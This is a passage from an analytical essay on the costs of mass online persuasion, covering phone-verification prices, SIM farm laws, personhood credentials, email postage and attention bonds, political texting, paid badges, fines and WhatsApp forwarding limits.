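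Influence operations may have used Facebook despite the missing effect there, because an operator can buy Facebook codes from any country, and extra demand spread worldwide would hardly move the price in one of them. The largest operations may not show up in the index at all. Dek points out that states often run their own infrastructure, though he suspects they still outsource some work to smaller sellers.

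Even if influence operations caused the whole increase, it would not have hindered them much. A 15 per cent rise adds 15 cents to the average WhatsApp price, or about $150 for 1,000 accounts. Such a small rise suggests either that demand grew little or that sellers can easily find more numbers.

### Laws against SIM farms

Russia and Britain have both tried to restrict the supply. A Russian law banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, and by September 2025 sellers had suspended codes for Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge announcement. Sellers in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. An operator using Russian numbers on Facebook or X could switch to British ones, which cost two cents more in the year the study covered, or 0.04 cents more per message over 50 messages. The law probably did more to protect Russians on WhatsApp and Telegram,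 where an outsider needs a Russian number to look local.

Britain banned SIM farms, devices that can use five or more SIM cards at once or in turn (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). The Home Office's *Preventing the use of SIM farms for fraud* reported that popular online marketplaces were selling them at low prices with little or no check on the buyer. The ban creates two offences, possessing a SIM farm and supplying one. According to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*, people are exempt if they have a good reason or, in the case of suppliers, have checked their customers adequately. The UK government set the maximum penalty at an unlimited fine in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

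The government announced this law in April 2025, which is the date the Cambridge announcement gives for the law itself. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the ban took effect six months later. In early November the National Crime Agency and the phone company VodafoneThree announced eight arrests and the recovery of over a million stolen card details from SIM farm operations that were sending fraudulent texts. In Baldock's *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (2026), Nick Sharp of the agency says the devices also let criminals create "huge numbers of fake online accounts".

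By early December the ban was about five weeks old, too new to judge from the price of British codes. The ban may raise the price for WhatsApp and Telegram, where British numbers have a special use. But a British SIM card can receive texts while roaming, so a farm abroad could still supply British numbers, and for Facebook or X the operator doesn't need a British number. Mobile News' *Ofcom orders tougher anti-scam measures for UK mobile operators* reports that the British telecoms regulator now requires phone companies to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send. This will probably matter less for fake accounts, because a SIM that only receives codes never reaches the limit.

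### One credential per person

Phone numbers are a poor way to limit accounts because one person can hold many SIM cards and one SIM card can serve many accounts. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account of that kind. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a digital credential that would provide this evidence without telling websites who the person is. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to connect a person's activity on one service with their activity on another.

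These seem to conflict, since a site has to recognise a person who comes back for a second account without knowing who they are. Cryptography can reconcile them. In one common design it works like this:

1. A person enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before.
2. The person's phone generates a secret number, x. The issuer adds a code derived from x to a list of valid credentials, without learning x itself.
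3. To join a service called S, the phone calculates a pseudonym, P = h(x, S), where h is a hash function like the one in Hashcash.
4. The phone sends P with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics which shows that P comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one.
5. The service rejects the sign-up if it already has an account under P, or has banned one.

A person always gets the same P on a given service, so a second account shows up as a duplicate. On another service the person gets a different P, and the services can't match the two values.

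A campaign that wanted to publish ten million posts from accounts that last 50 posts each would need 200,000 accounts. At ten cents per phone code, verifying them would cost $20,000, and the operator could buy more codes the same afternoon. With personhood credentials, the operator would need 200,000 different people. When the platform removes an account, that person's credential no longer works there, so each removal leaves fewer people to recruit.

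The limit is looser if a platform accepts several issuers, because a person could enrol with each and open one account per issuer. Five issuers would allow up to five accounts. Platforms and readers may also trust an account more once its owner has proved they are a person. If moderators then take longer to remove suspicious accounts, each credential can be used to send more messages.

### Who issues credentials now

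The largest scheme built for this purpose is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. People look into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their irises and converts the pattern into a code. If the code doesn't closely match an earlier one, the person receives a credential on their phone that works much like the design above. The scheme launched in 2023 and had verified about 12 million people by May 2025, roughly one person in 700 worldwide. A platform that required World ID would turn away nearly all its users, so for now services can only offer it as an option.

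Governments reach far more people. India's Aadhaar system, which compares fingerprints and irises to find duplicates, has enrolled more than a billion. European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the largest platforms will have to accept it from users who choose to log in with it. A conventional identity check can enforce one account per person, but it also reveals the person's name to the website or a company working for it.

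The price of a forged identity suggests how much such a check might add to an operator's costs. In September 2026, *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that criminals were selling, for as little as $200, complete synthetic identities that could pass banks' checks on new customers. Spread over 50 messages, that is $4 each, about nine times the cost of a hand-written post. But one forged identity can open accounts on many platforms, and K/n applies as it does to SIM cards. Used on ten platforms, a $200 identity costs $20 per account, or $0.40 per message, which is less than writing by hand. A platform can't prevent this on its own, because it doesn't see the accounts on the other nine.

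In-person checks would cost a forger far more. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify that online users are real and distinct, estimates that faking 6,200 users could cost about $17 million a month, or roughly $2,800 per user, including rent, staff and false documents. The paper describes its figures as rough, but even a tenth of that cost per user would be more than 1,000 times the price of a British phone code.

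### Renting real people

Real people can sell access to their identities, so buyers don't need to forge them. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who advertised on a site for small online jobs and acquired 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or 11 cents each. Software that detects fake accounts usually looks for signs that one person created them all, so it is unlikely to find accounts that many real people opened. National identity systems don't prevent resale either. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that had passed China's real-name check.

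Credentials make this trade harder. A worker can open several YouTube accounts today. If each account required a credential, the worker could open only one, and giving it up would leave none for personal use. CoinDesk reported in 2023 that sellers in China were offering World credentials for around $30. At 50 messages per account, that adds 60 cents to each message, more than Musser's 44 cents for a post written by hand.

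That price came from a time when few people had a credential to sell. If everyone had one, many would hold a credential for platforms they never use, and someone who doesn't want an X account loses nothing by giving one up. At $1.41 an hour, the lowest wage in Musser's data, ten minutes of a person's time is worth about 24 cents. If the rent fell to that, it would add about half a cent to the cost of each of 50 messages, close to what an American phone code adds. A platform could require credentials without excluding people only if they were widely adopted, but wide adoption would also make them cheaper to rent.

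Defenders of the idea answer that a credential can expire, or that the service can ask its holder to prove from time to time that the enrolled person is still present, for example by matching a face. The operator would then have to pay the lender repeatedly. They also argue that recruiting is risky for an organisation that wants to stay hidden, since any of 200,000 lenders might tell a journalist that somebody paid for an account.

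Showing the credential issuer's country would also help, though users would give up a little privacy. The Cambridge team suggested that platforms label accounts with their country of origin, as X has started to do, but noted that many sellers offer ways round these labels. The country on a credential would be harder to disguise than that of an internet connection. An operation posing as American voters would have to rent credentials from Americans, whose time costs more than $1.41 an hour, much as an operation on WhatsApp has to buy local numbers.

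No version of the scheme controls what the owner of a credential posts. A party's supporters can each verify themselves honestly and then let the party's software write and publish from their accounts. Every account belongs to a real person who holds no other, so they all pass the credential check. The check does limit the campaign to one account per supporter, whereas a campaign of invented citizens has no such limit.

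### People without a credential

The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people lack official identification. Others have no smartphone, live far from an enrolment office, or have irises or fingerprints that scanners read badly. Phone verification also excludes people, including those who share a phone or can't afford to keep a number. But many more people have a phone number than would have a new credential in its first years.

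Adler and colleagues recommend that services keep other ways to take part. A platform might let people without credentials post, but show their posts to fewer strangers. Attackers will also use an alternative that is easy, as bots do when reCAPTCHA falls back on a picture puzzle, but a hard one excludes the people it was meant to help. Giving unverified accounts less reach is probably the best compromise, because it makes a mass sender's posts less likely to be seen and still lets honest newcomers write to friends.

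Paying people to enrol reaches more of them, but can undermine their consent. World gave its early users cryptocurrency. Brazil's data protection authority stopped such payments in January 2025, saying they interfered with free consent, particularly for people who needed the money. Regulators in Spain, Kenya and Hong Kong had already ordered World to stop collecting biometric data.

### Anonymity and the issuer's power

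South Korea tested the cruder method of checking real names. From 2007, large websites there had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. By the communications regulator's count, the share of abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point in the first year. The law was aimed at abuse, which people often commit under their own names, so this result doesn't show how well an identity check would work against fake accounts. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from one internet company, which showed the danger of storing names alongside comments. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012.

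Pseudonyms calculated from a secret avoid that danger because the website never holds the person's name, but they create a smaller danger. Anyone who obtains x, such as police who seize the phone, can calculate P for every service and find all of the person's accounts. With ordinary pseudonyms, the person can at least keep some accounts off the phone.

People also have good reasons to hold more than one account. A teacher may want separate private and professional accounts, and someone escaping a violent partner may need to start again under a new name. A platform could allow three accounts per credential, which would serve nearly everyone, but anyone renting credentials to create fake accounts would then pay a third as much for each account.

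The issuer of a personhood credential can refuse to enrol someone or withdraw their credential, and if every major platform requires one, that person loses access to all of them. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls access. But adding issuers weakens the limit on accounts per person, because each person can hold more accounts and there are more places where a dishonest clerk can sell enrolments.

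An issuer can also create credentials for people who don't exist. States run many of the largest influence operations and issue most identity documents. A government with 100 million citizens could invent 200,000 more, which would give it enough accounts for ten million posts at 50 posts each. The invented citizens would add only 0.2% to its list, which an outside auditor would struggle to notice. A platform that suspected this could refuse that government's credentials, but the country's honest citizens would lose their accounts too.

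## Stamps, deposits and paid messages: charging senders money

Charging senders money doesn't require anyone to decide which senders are real people. A government with 200,000 invented citizens pays for each of their messages like everyone else. Engineers and economists have discussed some form of postage for email since 1992, but it has never caught on. Bulk text messages, by contrast, have nearly always cost money to send.

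### Postage for email

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted in Davos that spam would be "solved" within two years (Prince, 2009, *Bill Gates’ Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow*). He expected several methods to contribute, but thought that "in the long run, the monetary method will be dominant" (Mara, 2004, *Major ISPs Ponder ‘Postage’ To Stem Spam*). Taipei Times (2004) gave the likely price as a penny or less per email. At a full penny, sending ten emails a day would cost about $36 a year, and sending a million spam emails would cost $10,000.

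A penny is about a thousand times the charge needed to make Storm's pharmacy spam unprofitable, but a much smaller stamp can cost more to handle than it is worth. John Levine, the email specialist who had reviewed proof-of-work schemes, doubted that a stamp bank could process payments for even a hundredth of a cent each when every mistake costs real money, calling that "considerably beyond the state of the art". A penny stamp would cover the handling, but it would also charge honest groups for every member on their mailing lists.

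Postage schemes faced other obstacles. MIT Technology Review's *A Better Way To Squelch Spam?* (2004) noted that dozens of schemes for tiny online payments had already failed, and that nobody had settled who would redeem a stamp, who could tax it or who was liable if it was false. Its writers were developing a rival system based on proof of work. Filters were also improving. Internet News' *Gates Wants to Can Spam* quoted a Microsoft director as saying that the company's filters caught 85% of the spam it received, and added that the postage project had drawn less attention than Gates may have expected. Yahoo's researchers tried again in 2009 with a voluntary one-cent stamp whose proceeds would go to charity. It never got beyond research, according to Word to the Wise's *E-Postage Just Won't Die* (2009).

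The only charge that large mail providers introduced was for "certified" email. In 2006 AOL and Yahoo agreed to deliver it for a company called Goodmail at a quarter of a cent per message. According to eWeek's *Goodmail, One Year Later*, Goodmail vetted the senders, and their messages then skipped AOL's usual spam filters and carried a special mark. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this "pay to speak". EFF (2006) argued that a provider paid to let messages past its filters has a reason to make the filters stricter for everyone else, and that small non-commercial mailing lists would suffer most.

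That didn't happen on any scale. EFF later acknowledged that AOL and Yahoo had promised to keep their free lists of approved senders. Spam Resource's *Mourning the Loss of DearAOL.com* (2008) reported that the great majority of mailing lists its writer knew of were reaching AOL without paying. But a free route that works for honest senders is also open to spammers, so the fee couldn't reduce spam. It only bought preferential delivery for companies that could afford it. Goodmail closed in 2011.

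### Deposits that the recipient can keep

A stamp costs the same whether or not the recipient is glad to get the message. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a charge that depends on the answer. They called it an attention bond, and it works like this:

1. The recipient sets a price, φ, for messages from strangers.
2. A stranger who wants to write puts down a deposit of at least φ. Without one, the mail system destroys the message.
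3. The recipient reads the message and then either keeps the deposit or gives it back.
4. The recipient can add the sender to a list of known contacts, who need no deposit.

If recipients keep a deposit of φ with probability p, the expected cost of a message is p × φ. With a 50-cent deposit, an honest person who writes to 100 strangers in a year and loses two deposits pays $1. An advertiser who writes to a million strangers and loses 90% of the deposits pays $450,000.

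| | Honest sender, 100 messages | Mass sender, 1,000,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50-cent stamp | $50 | $500,000 |
| 50-cent deposit | $1 | $450,000 |
| Cost per message with the deposit | 1 cent | 45 cents |

The deposit costs the mass sender almost as much as the stamp would, and brings the cost of a propaganda post back to the 44 cents it once took to write one by hand. The honest sender pays a fiftieth of the stamp price. None of the other barriers comes close to this asymmetry between what the two senders pay while charging a propagandist so much.

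The asymmetry is the ratio between the two values of p, the share of recipients who keep each sender's deposit, so it depends on what recipients choose to do. With a 50-cent deposit, a campaigner for an unpopular local cause, 40% of whose neighbours keep the money, would pay an average of 20 cents a message. A propagandist who tells people what they already believe might lose only 10% of deposits and pay five cents. Recipients also gain by keeping deposits from people they were glad to hear from. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why they might return the money, including that a recipient known for returning deposits will attract better offers and that two people who expect to keep writing to each other gain nothing by charging each other.

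### Can a deposit beat a perfect filter?

Loder and colleagues argue that a deposit can leave people better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake. Such a filter blocks every message the recipient would rather not read, including some whose value to the sender far outweighs the annoyance to the recipient. If an advertiser values a reading at ten cents and the recipient loses three cents' worth of time, a payment of six cents to the recipient leaves both better off, but the filter prevents the exchange.

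The condition is easiest to see when sending is free. Let S be the most that any sender would pay to have a message read, with senders' values spread evenly from zero to S. Let the value of a message to the recipient, after subtracting the trouble of reading it, be spread evenly from −L to G, with average m = (G − L)/2. The deposit that serves the recipient best is (S − m)/2, and it beats the perfect filter for the recipient when

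(S + m)² / 4S > G² / (2(G + L))

The left side is the recipient's average gain per possible message with a deposit, and the right side is the gain with a filter. (The condition printed in the paper squares the deposit itself, which doesn't match its own proof. This version follows the proof.)

Take S = 10 cents, L = 8 cents and G = 2 cents. The filter lets through the best fifth of messages, which are worth an average of one cent each to the recipient, so the gain is 0.2 cents per possible message. The best deposit is 6.5 cents. About a third of messages (35%) are worth that much to their senders, and the recipient collects 6.5 cents on each and loses an average of three cents by reading it. The gain is about 1.2 cents per possible message, six times as much as with the filter. If no sender values a reading at more than two cents, the filter does better, because any deposit that covers the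 recipient's average loss drives away every sender, including the welcome ones.

The claim depends on strong assumptions:

- The recipient keeps every deposit, so in this comparison the bond is really a stamp that the recipient prices and collects.
- All senders are of one type, and what a message is worth to its sender has no connection with what it is worth to the recipient.
- Payments cost nothing to handle.

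Loder and colleagues accept that the first two assumptions don't match real media, and they relax them later in the paper. Their assumption that a message affects only its sender and recipient matters more for persuasion. In the worked example, 80% of the delivered messages are still unwelcome, and the recipient is content because each one comes with 6.5 cents. That is a good outcome for advertising, but if the message is a false story about an election, the recipient may be satisfied with the money while other voters bear the harm. A filter that blocked the story would then be better for everyone else.

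The bond also depends on one recipient deciding each case, which suits email and direct messages. A public post can have thousands of readers, and the paper doesn't specify whose judgement would count.

### Why nobody built it

Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, objected that real money would attract worse crooks than spam does. Fake banks would issue worthless deposits, and swindlers would trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. The number of payments was also a problem. Levine estimated that even if only one email in a hundred carried a deposit, the system would need to handle roughly a thousand times as many payments as PayPal, which then handled about 500,000 a day.

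Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warned that botnets might make this scheme infeasible too, since the spam would go out at the expense of the hijacked computers' owners. The flaw is less serious than it was for proof of work, because people notice missing money more readily than stolen computer time, and a mail program could refuse to stake more than a dollar a day without asking. At 50 cents a deposit, that would limit each hijacked machine to two messages a day, compared with the 47,000 that spamming machines once averaged.

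Levine hadn't changed position by 2024, writing that the payment problems would be "way worse" than spam. Levine (2024), in *The Decline and Fall of Internet Email?*, added that only systems with a central point of control seem able to deal with spam. Charges for reaching strangers have in fact appeared inside apps that a single company runs:

- LinkedIn sells credits for messages to people outside a user's network, and returns the credit if the recipient answers within 90 days. This is close to an attention bond, except that the company keeps the money when nobody answers.
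- Telegram has since 2025 let paying subscribers charge strangers for messages in Stars, the app's own currency, which go to the recipient.

Both protect the people who use them. A mass sender on Telegram can skip users who charge and message the rest, so the fee would limit a campaign only if most users set one.

### A penny a text

American political campaigns already pay for each text message, so their texting is a test of whether charging a few cents per message deters persuasion. Scola (2024), in *Why Are Annoying Political Texts Out of Control?*, collected prices for the main ways of reaching a voter.

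| Method | Price each | Cost for 100,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| Text with a photo | 5 cents | $5,000 |
| Phone bank, one-minute call | 3–8 cents | $3,000–$8,000 |
| Postcard | 25 cents | $25,000 |
| Glossy mailer | $1.50 | $150,000 |

KPBS (2024) found a similar gap in San Diego, where mailing the city's likely voters would cost $170,000 to $200,000 and texting them would cost $15,000 to $20,000.

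The price didn't deter campaigns. Robokiller, which makes software to block spam calls, counted 15 billion political texts in 2022. At a penny each, they would have cost about $150 million. In the summer of 2024, Alex Quilici of YouMail, another blocking company, put the traffic at more than 100 million texts a week (WBUR, 2024). Before the election, he thought it might reach a billion a week (WBHM, *Political texts are pinging off the rails*). By October 2026 the number of texts was in the tens of billions (Mesmer, 2026, *Political texts are surging in 2026*), and campaigns were sending record volumes the day before the midterm elections (Mesmer, 2026, *Political text messages*).

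These counts are too inconsistent to measure growth. Robokiller's 15 billion averages 290 million a week over 2022, nearly three times YouMail's figure for a busy month of a presidential race. But every estimate is in the billions a year.

A charge of a penny per text still keeps the numbers far below those of free email. Spammers in 2008 sent as many emails in three hours as American campaigns sent texts in all of 2022, though the senders differ too much for a strict comparison. Storm could not have afforded a penny an email, but a political campaign breaks even at that price if one recipient in 2,500 gives $25. Most of the texts Scola describes ask for money, so the donations pay for the next batch. Scola received 37 such requests in a week from one Senate candidate.

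The price also did not make campaigns careful about whom they texted. *Wired* reporter Dhruv Mehrotra received nearly 2,000 fundraising texts meant for somebody else, according to Political Wire's *The Center of America’s Political Spam Text Hell* (2026). At Scola's price, those mistakes cost the senders about $20 in total. Recipients can reply STOP, but this removes them from only one campaign's list. Both parties buy phone numbers for their voter files, and other campaigns go on using those files, as Drusch (2026) explains in *‘There’s no way to stop them’*.

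Until recently, a campaign that wanted a conversation with each voter also had to pay someone to type. AI removes that cost, and firms now sell AI-written conversations to campaigns. One firm, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts by July 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a partner told OPB (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). At a penny a text, that is about a dollar per conversation. Once a voter answers, ten replies cost ten cents to deliver and about 0.4 cents to write with a small model. At Musser's 44 cents for a hand-written post, writing them would have cost $4.40. The delivery charge is now almost the whole cost, and it is too low to deter a sender who values those ten replies at more than about ten cents.

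### Paying to post

Social platforms have experimented with charging for the account instead of the message. In October 2023 X began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines in which new users had to pay $1 a year to post. People who didn't pay could still read.

A one-dollar fee adds two cents to each message if the account delivers 50 messages, and about half a cent if it delivers 190. Either amount would make the small-model campaign in the opening section unprofitable, because that campaign breaks even at half a cent per message and already has to cover text and a phone code. An honest user who posts 500 times a year would pay a fifth of a cent per post. The trial covered only two countries, so an operator could register accounts elsewhere, as buyers of phone codes do. Charging in every country would prevent this, but operators could also pay with stolen cards.

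X's paid badge charges senders but can make mass persuasion more profitable, because the fee buys them more readers. Twitter had given a blue tick to well-known people and organisations after checking who they were. From late 2022 anyone could buy one, at first for $8 a month, and X then ranked subscribers' replies above those of other users. An account that pays for one month and posts 50 times spends 16 cents per post. In the opening section's example, one viewer in a thousand is persuaded and each persuaded person is worth $50, so each viewer is worth five cents. If the badge brings four more viewers per post, it pays for itself.

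The evidence on who uses the badge for influence is only suggestive. In October 2023 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, examined the 250 most popular posts on X that repeated any of ten false or unsupported claims about the Israel-Hamas war. Accounts with the paid badge had written 74% of them. Since X promotes its subscribers' posts, subscribers would probably also dominate a list of popular true posts, and NewsGuard didn't establish that any of the accounts belonged to an organised campaign. The figure does show that the fee wasn't keeping false claims off the platform.

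In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Of this, €45 million was for selling a "verification" badge (EU Law Radar, *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*), which the Commission found had misled users because it didn't confirm who held the account (UKE, the Polish regulator, *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA*, 2025). The law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it forbids them to suggest that they have when they haven't. The badge exposed users to scams and impersonation, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Another €40 million was for withholding data from researchers, who need it to find influence operations.

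### Fines as a cost per message

A legal penalty is a charge that only some senders end up paying. If a campaign sends N messages, and the sender expects to pay a fine F with probability P, the penalty adds

P × F / N

to the cost of each message. The clearest American case is the fake Biden call. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. The New Orleans magician who made the recording said that it took less than 20 minutes and that Kramer paid $150. The state attorney general's office estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out, so the recording cost between 0.6 and three cents a call.

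The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. When the FCC proposed the fine, Fortune (2024) reported that it was the agency's first involving generative AI. Kramer had broken an older law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids disguising where a call comes from in order to deceive (Perkins Coie, a law firm, 2024). Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million after the FCC first sought $2 million (WBUR, 2024). Kramer also faced more than two dozen criminal charges in New Hampshire, but a jury acquitted Kramer of all of them in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

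Kramer's fine comes to between $240 and $1,200 a call. Even if he had put his chance of paying it at one in a thousand, the expected fine would have been 24 cents to $1.20 a call, far more than the recording cost per call. That ought to be a strong deterrent for a named consultant in the United States.

A fine's deterrent effect weakens quickly as the sender gets larger or further away. A $6 million fine spread over ten million posts adds a cent to the expected cost of each only if the sender thinks there is at least a 1.7% chance of having to pay. An agency working for a foreign government can treat that chance as zero, because no American regulator can collect from it. A fixed fine also costs less per message as a campaign sends more, so regulators would have to set fines per message to discourage volume.

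Fining the companies that carry the messages avoids some of this, since they are easier to find than their customers and have more to lose. It resembles the pressure on spammers' banks, except that there are many more phone companies. Of the 9,242 that had filed with the FCC by September 2025, fewer than half had fully installed software to fight robocalls, CBS News reported. Total volume has barely changed, with YouMail estimating 50 to 55 billion robocalls a year over the past five years, according to letters from Congress's Joint Economic Committee. So cheap voice cloning has not yet caused a large increase in calls either.

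### Who can afford to pay

The most common objection to charging is that it favours rich persuaders, and the prices here support it. At a penny a message, a campaign of ten million posts would cost $100,000, which is little compared with the $60 million or more that governments paid private firms for such operations in under two years. A tenants' group that texts its 5,000 members twice a week would pay $5,200 a year, and would probably stop sending before the campaign did.

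Marshall Van Alstyne, one of the inventors of the attention bond, made a similar point about certified email, telling BU Today that it would reduce fraud but increase advertising, since companies that could afford the fee would look legitimate. Supporters of deposits reply that the tenants' group would pay almost nothing, because members who joined willingly would return the money or list the group as a known contact. That holds for groups writing to their own members, but it helps much less when a poor group wants to persuade strangers, as a campaign of any size must.

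Deposits are also harder for poor senders to afford. Levine noted that a couple of dollars could be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might have no bank account to pay it from. Recipients could ask for smaller deposits from senders in poorer countries, but then mass senders would send from those countries, just as they now buy the cheapest phone numbers.

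Fees can also make senders look more credible, as X's badge did. Platforms can avoid this by charging without showing readers who has paid. In an experiment with email postage by Robert Kraut and others, cited by Loder and colleagues, charging made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Recipients didn't treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. A charge can therefore reduce messages without a badge, and X would have avoided the €45 million part of its fine if it had sold better placement without calling it verification.

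If the first 20 messages a day were free and each one after that cost a penny, most honest people would never pay. But an operator with 200,000 accounts would get four million free messages a day, so a free allowance would also need a strict limit on how many accounts one operator can hold.

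## Forwarding and sending limits on messaging apps and social platforms

A sending limit caps how many messages an account can send in a given period. A limit costs senders nothing until they reach it, and they can then switch to another account, whereas a price applies to every message from every account. Sending V messages a day under a daily cap of q takes V/q accounts, and the cost of that depends on the price and lifetime of each account.

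Halving L, the number of messages an account sends before it is removed, doubles the account cost per message, a/L. A daily cap of q messages reduces L if the platform removes fake accounts after T days, because each account then delivers at most q × T messages. If the platform removes an account once enough readers have complained about it, a slower account lasts longer, so the operator needs more accounts at any one time but the account cost per message stays the same.

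The table shows the case where a cap works best. The campaign sends 100,000 messages a day from accounts that cost ten cents each, and the platform removes each account after 30 days.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts needed at once | Price of those accounts | Messages per account | Account cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | $200 | 1,500 | 0.007 cents |
| 10 | 10,000 | $1,000 | 300 | 0.033 cents |
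| 1 | 100,000 | $10,000 | 30 | 0.33 cents |

Even a cap of one message a day wouldn't stop the small-model campaign described in the opening section, which breaks even at half a cent per message and spends 0.037 cents on text. Stopping it would take a cap of about five messages a week, and many honest people post more than that.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. It therefore can't filter out false claims as a mail provider filters out spam, but it can limit how easily messages spread. Users can forward a message to other chats, including groups, with a few taps, and could originally forward it to as many as 256 chats at once. In 2018, after mobs in India killed people over false rumours spread on the app, WhatsApp began to lower that limit.

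| Date | Limit | Effect reported by WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20 chats at once, or five in India, as a test | Forwarding fell "significantly" |
| January 2019 | Five chats at once everywhere | 25% fewer forwards in total after these early limits |
| April 2020 | One chat at a time for messages already forwarded many times | 70% fewer "highly forwarded" messages |

In India, WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button beside photos and videos (Fortune, 2018). The company evaluated the test for six months before extending the limit of five to everyone (WhatsApp, 2018). The 25% figure comes from the announcement of the one-chat rule (WhatsApp, 2020), which doesn't make clear which of the earlier steps the figure reflects. The 70% figure comes from a company statement published later that month (9to5Google, 2020).

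The 70% fall is large, but it covers only the kind of forward that the new rule restricted. WhatsApp announced the fall within about two weeks of the rule, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). The rule also came just after forwarding had surged at the start of the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. People can copy a text into a new message instead of forwarding it, which resets its forward count to zero. WhatsApp didn't report how many people did this, or how many fewer people saw false claims.

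The rule also does not prevent mass forwarding, which MacRumors (2020) pointed out was still possible with a lot more repetitive effort. That effort deters a person with a phone much more than it deters a program.

Forwarding limits reduce the free distribution a campaign gets when readers pass on its messages. They don't stop the campaign's own accounts from sending a fresh copy to each chat. Suppose each message reaches one person directly and nine more through forwards. If a limit removes 70% of those forwards, the audience falls from 10 people to 3.7, so the campaign pays 2.7 times as much for each person it reaches. The limit does this without anyone having to pay a fee or identify the campaign's accounts.

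### Slowing a message without stopping it

The best independent evidence is a simulation based on real WhatsApp groups. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined public groups that discussed politics in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected their messages for about two and a half months around each country's election. They tracked 784,000 different images, which are easier to trace than text because people rarely alter them.

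The simulation starts with one person who shares a message. Everyone in the groups that receive it may then share it with a limited number of other groups. The researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. A low limit slowed the spread about tenfold, however viral the message was, though the paper's conclusion gives a delay of up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. A viral message still reached nearly everyone eventually.

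They then set the simulation's speed to match how quickly real images had moved between groups, with a forwarding limit of five and about one in ten exposed people sharing.

| Country | Public groups | Users | Simulated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 60% of users exposed in 200 minutes |
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | About half of users reached in two days |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | More than two weeks to reach 80% of users |

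India was fastest partly because its groups contained more automated, spam-like posting.

A rough calculation shows why groups weaken the limit. Suppose m people read a message in each chat, a share α of them forward it, and each forwards it to φ chats. Each chat then passes the message to

R = m × α × φ

new chats. A message spreads if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. The Indian groups had about 62 users each.

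| Forwarding limit, φ | Personal chats, 10% forward | Groups of 62, 10% forward | Groups of 62, 0.1% forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 124 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.06 |

Lowering the limit from 20 to five would stop a popular message from spreading through personal chats and a dull one from spreading through groups. Even a limit of one wouldn't stop a popular message from spreading through groups. The calculation overstates the spread because it assumes that everyone forwards to as many chats as the limit allows and that no two chats share a reader, but 6.2 is far enough above one to leave a lot of room for error.

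Group size matters as much as the forwarding limit, and WhatsApp has been raising the maximum size. In November 2026 it began to increase the maximum from 1,024 members to 1,500, according to Crónica Viva's *Chats grupales y comunidades* (2026). In 2019, when the maximum was 256, forwarding a message to five full groups reached at most 1,280 people, fewer than forwarding it to one full group of 1,500 reaches now. Few groups are full, but someone who wants to spread a message would look for those that are.

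A delay can still be useful. In the simplest version of the simulation, people never lose interest in a message, so a limit could do little except delay it. But about 80% of real images that appeared in at least two groups lasted no more than two days, and a tenfold delay could mean that such an image disappears before most people see it. A slower spread also gives fact-checkers time to respond. When de Freitas Melo and colleagues gave messages a limited life, those that circulated for 100 rounds still reached more than half of users, and those that circulated for 150 reached almost everyone. They suggested that the platform disable forwarding for an individual message after about 50 rounds.

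Their data cover only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. They treat their results as a lower bound on how far messages can spread across the whole app. This is reasonable for the number of people reached, but a family group may respond to a stranger's political image quite differently than a public group would.

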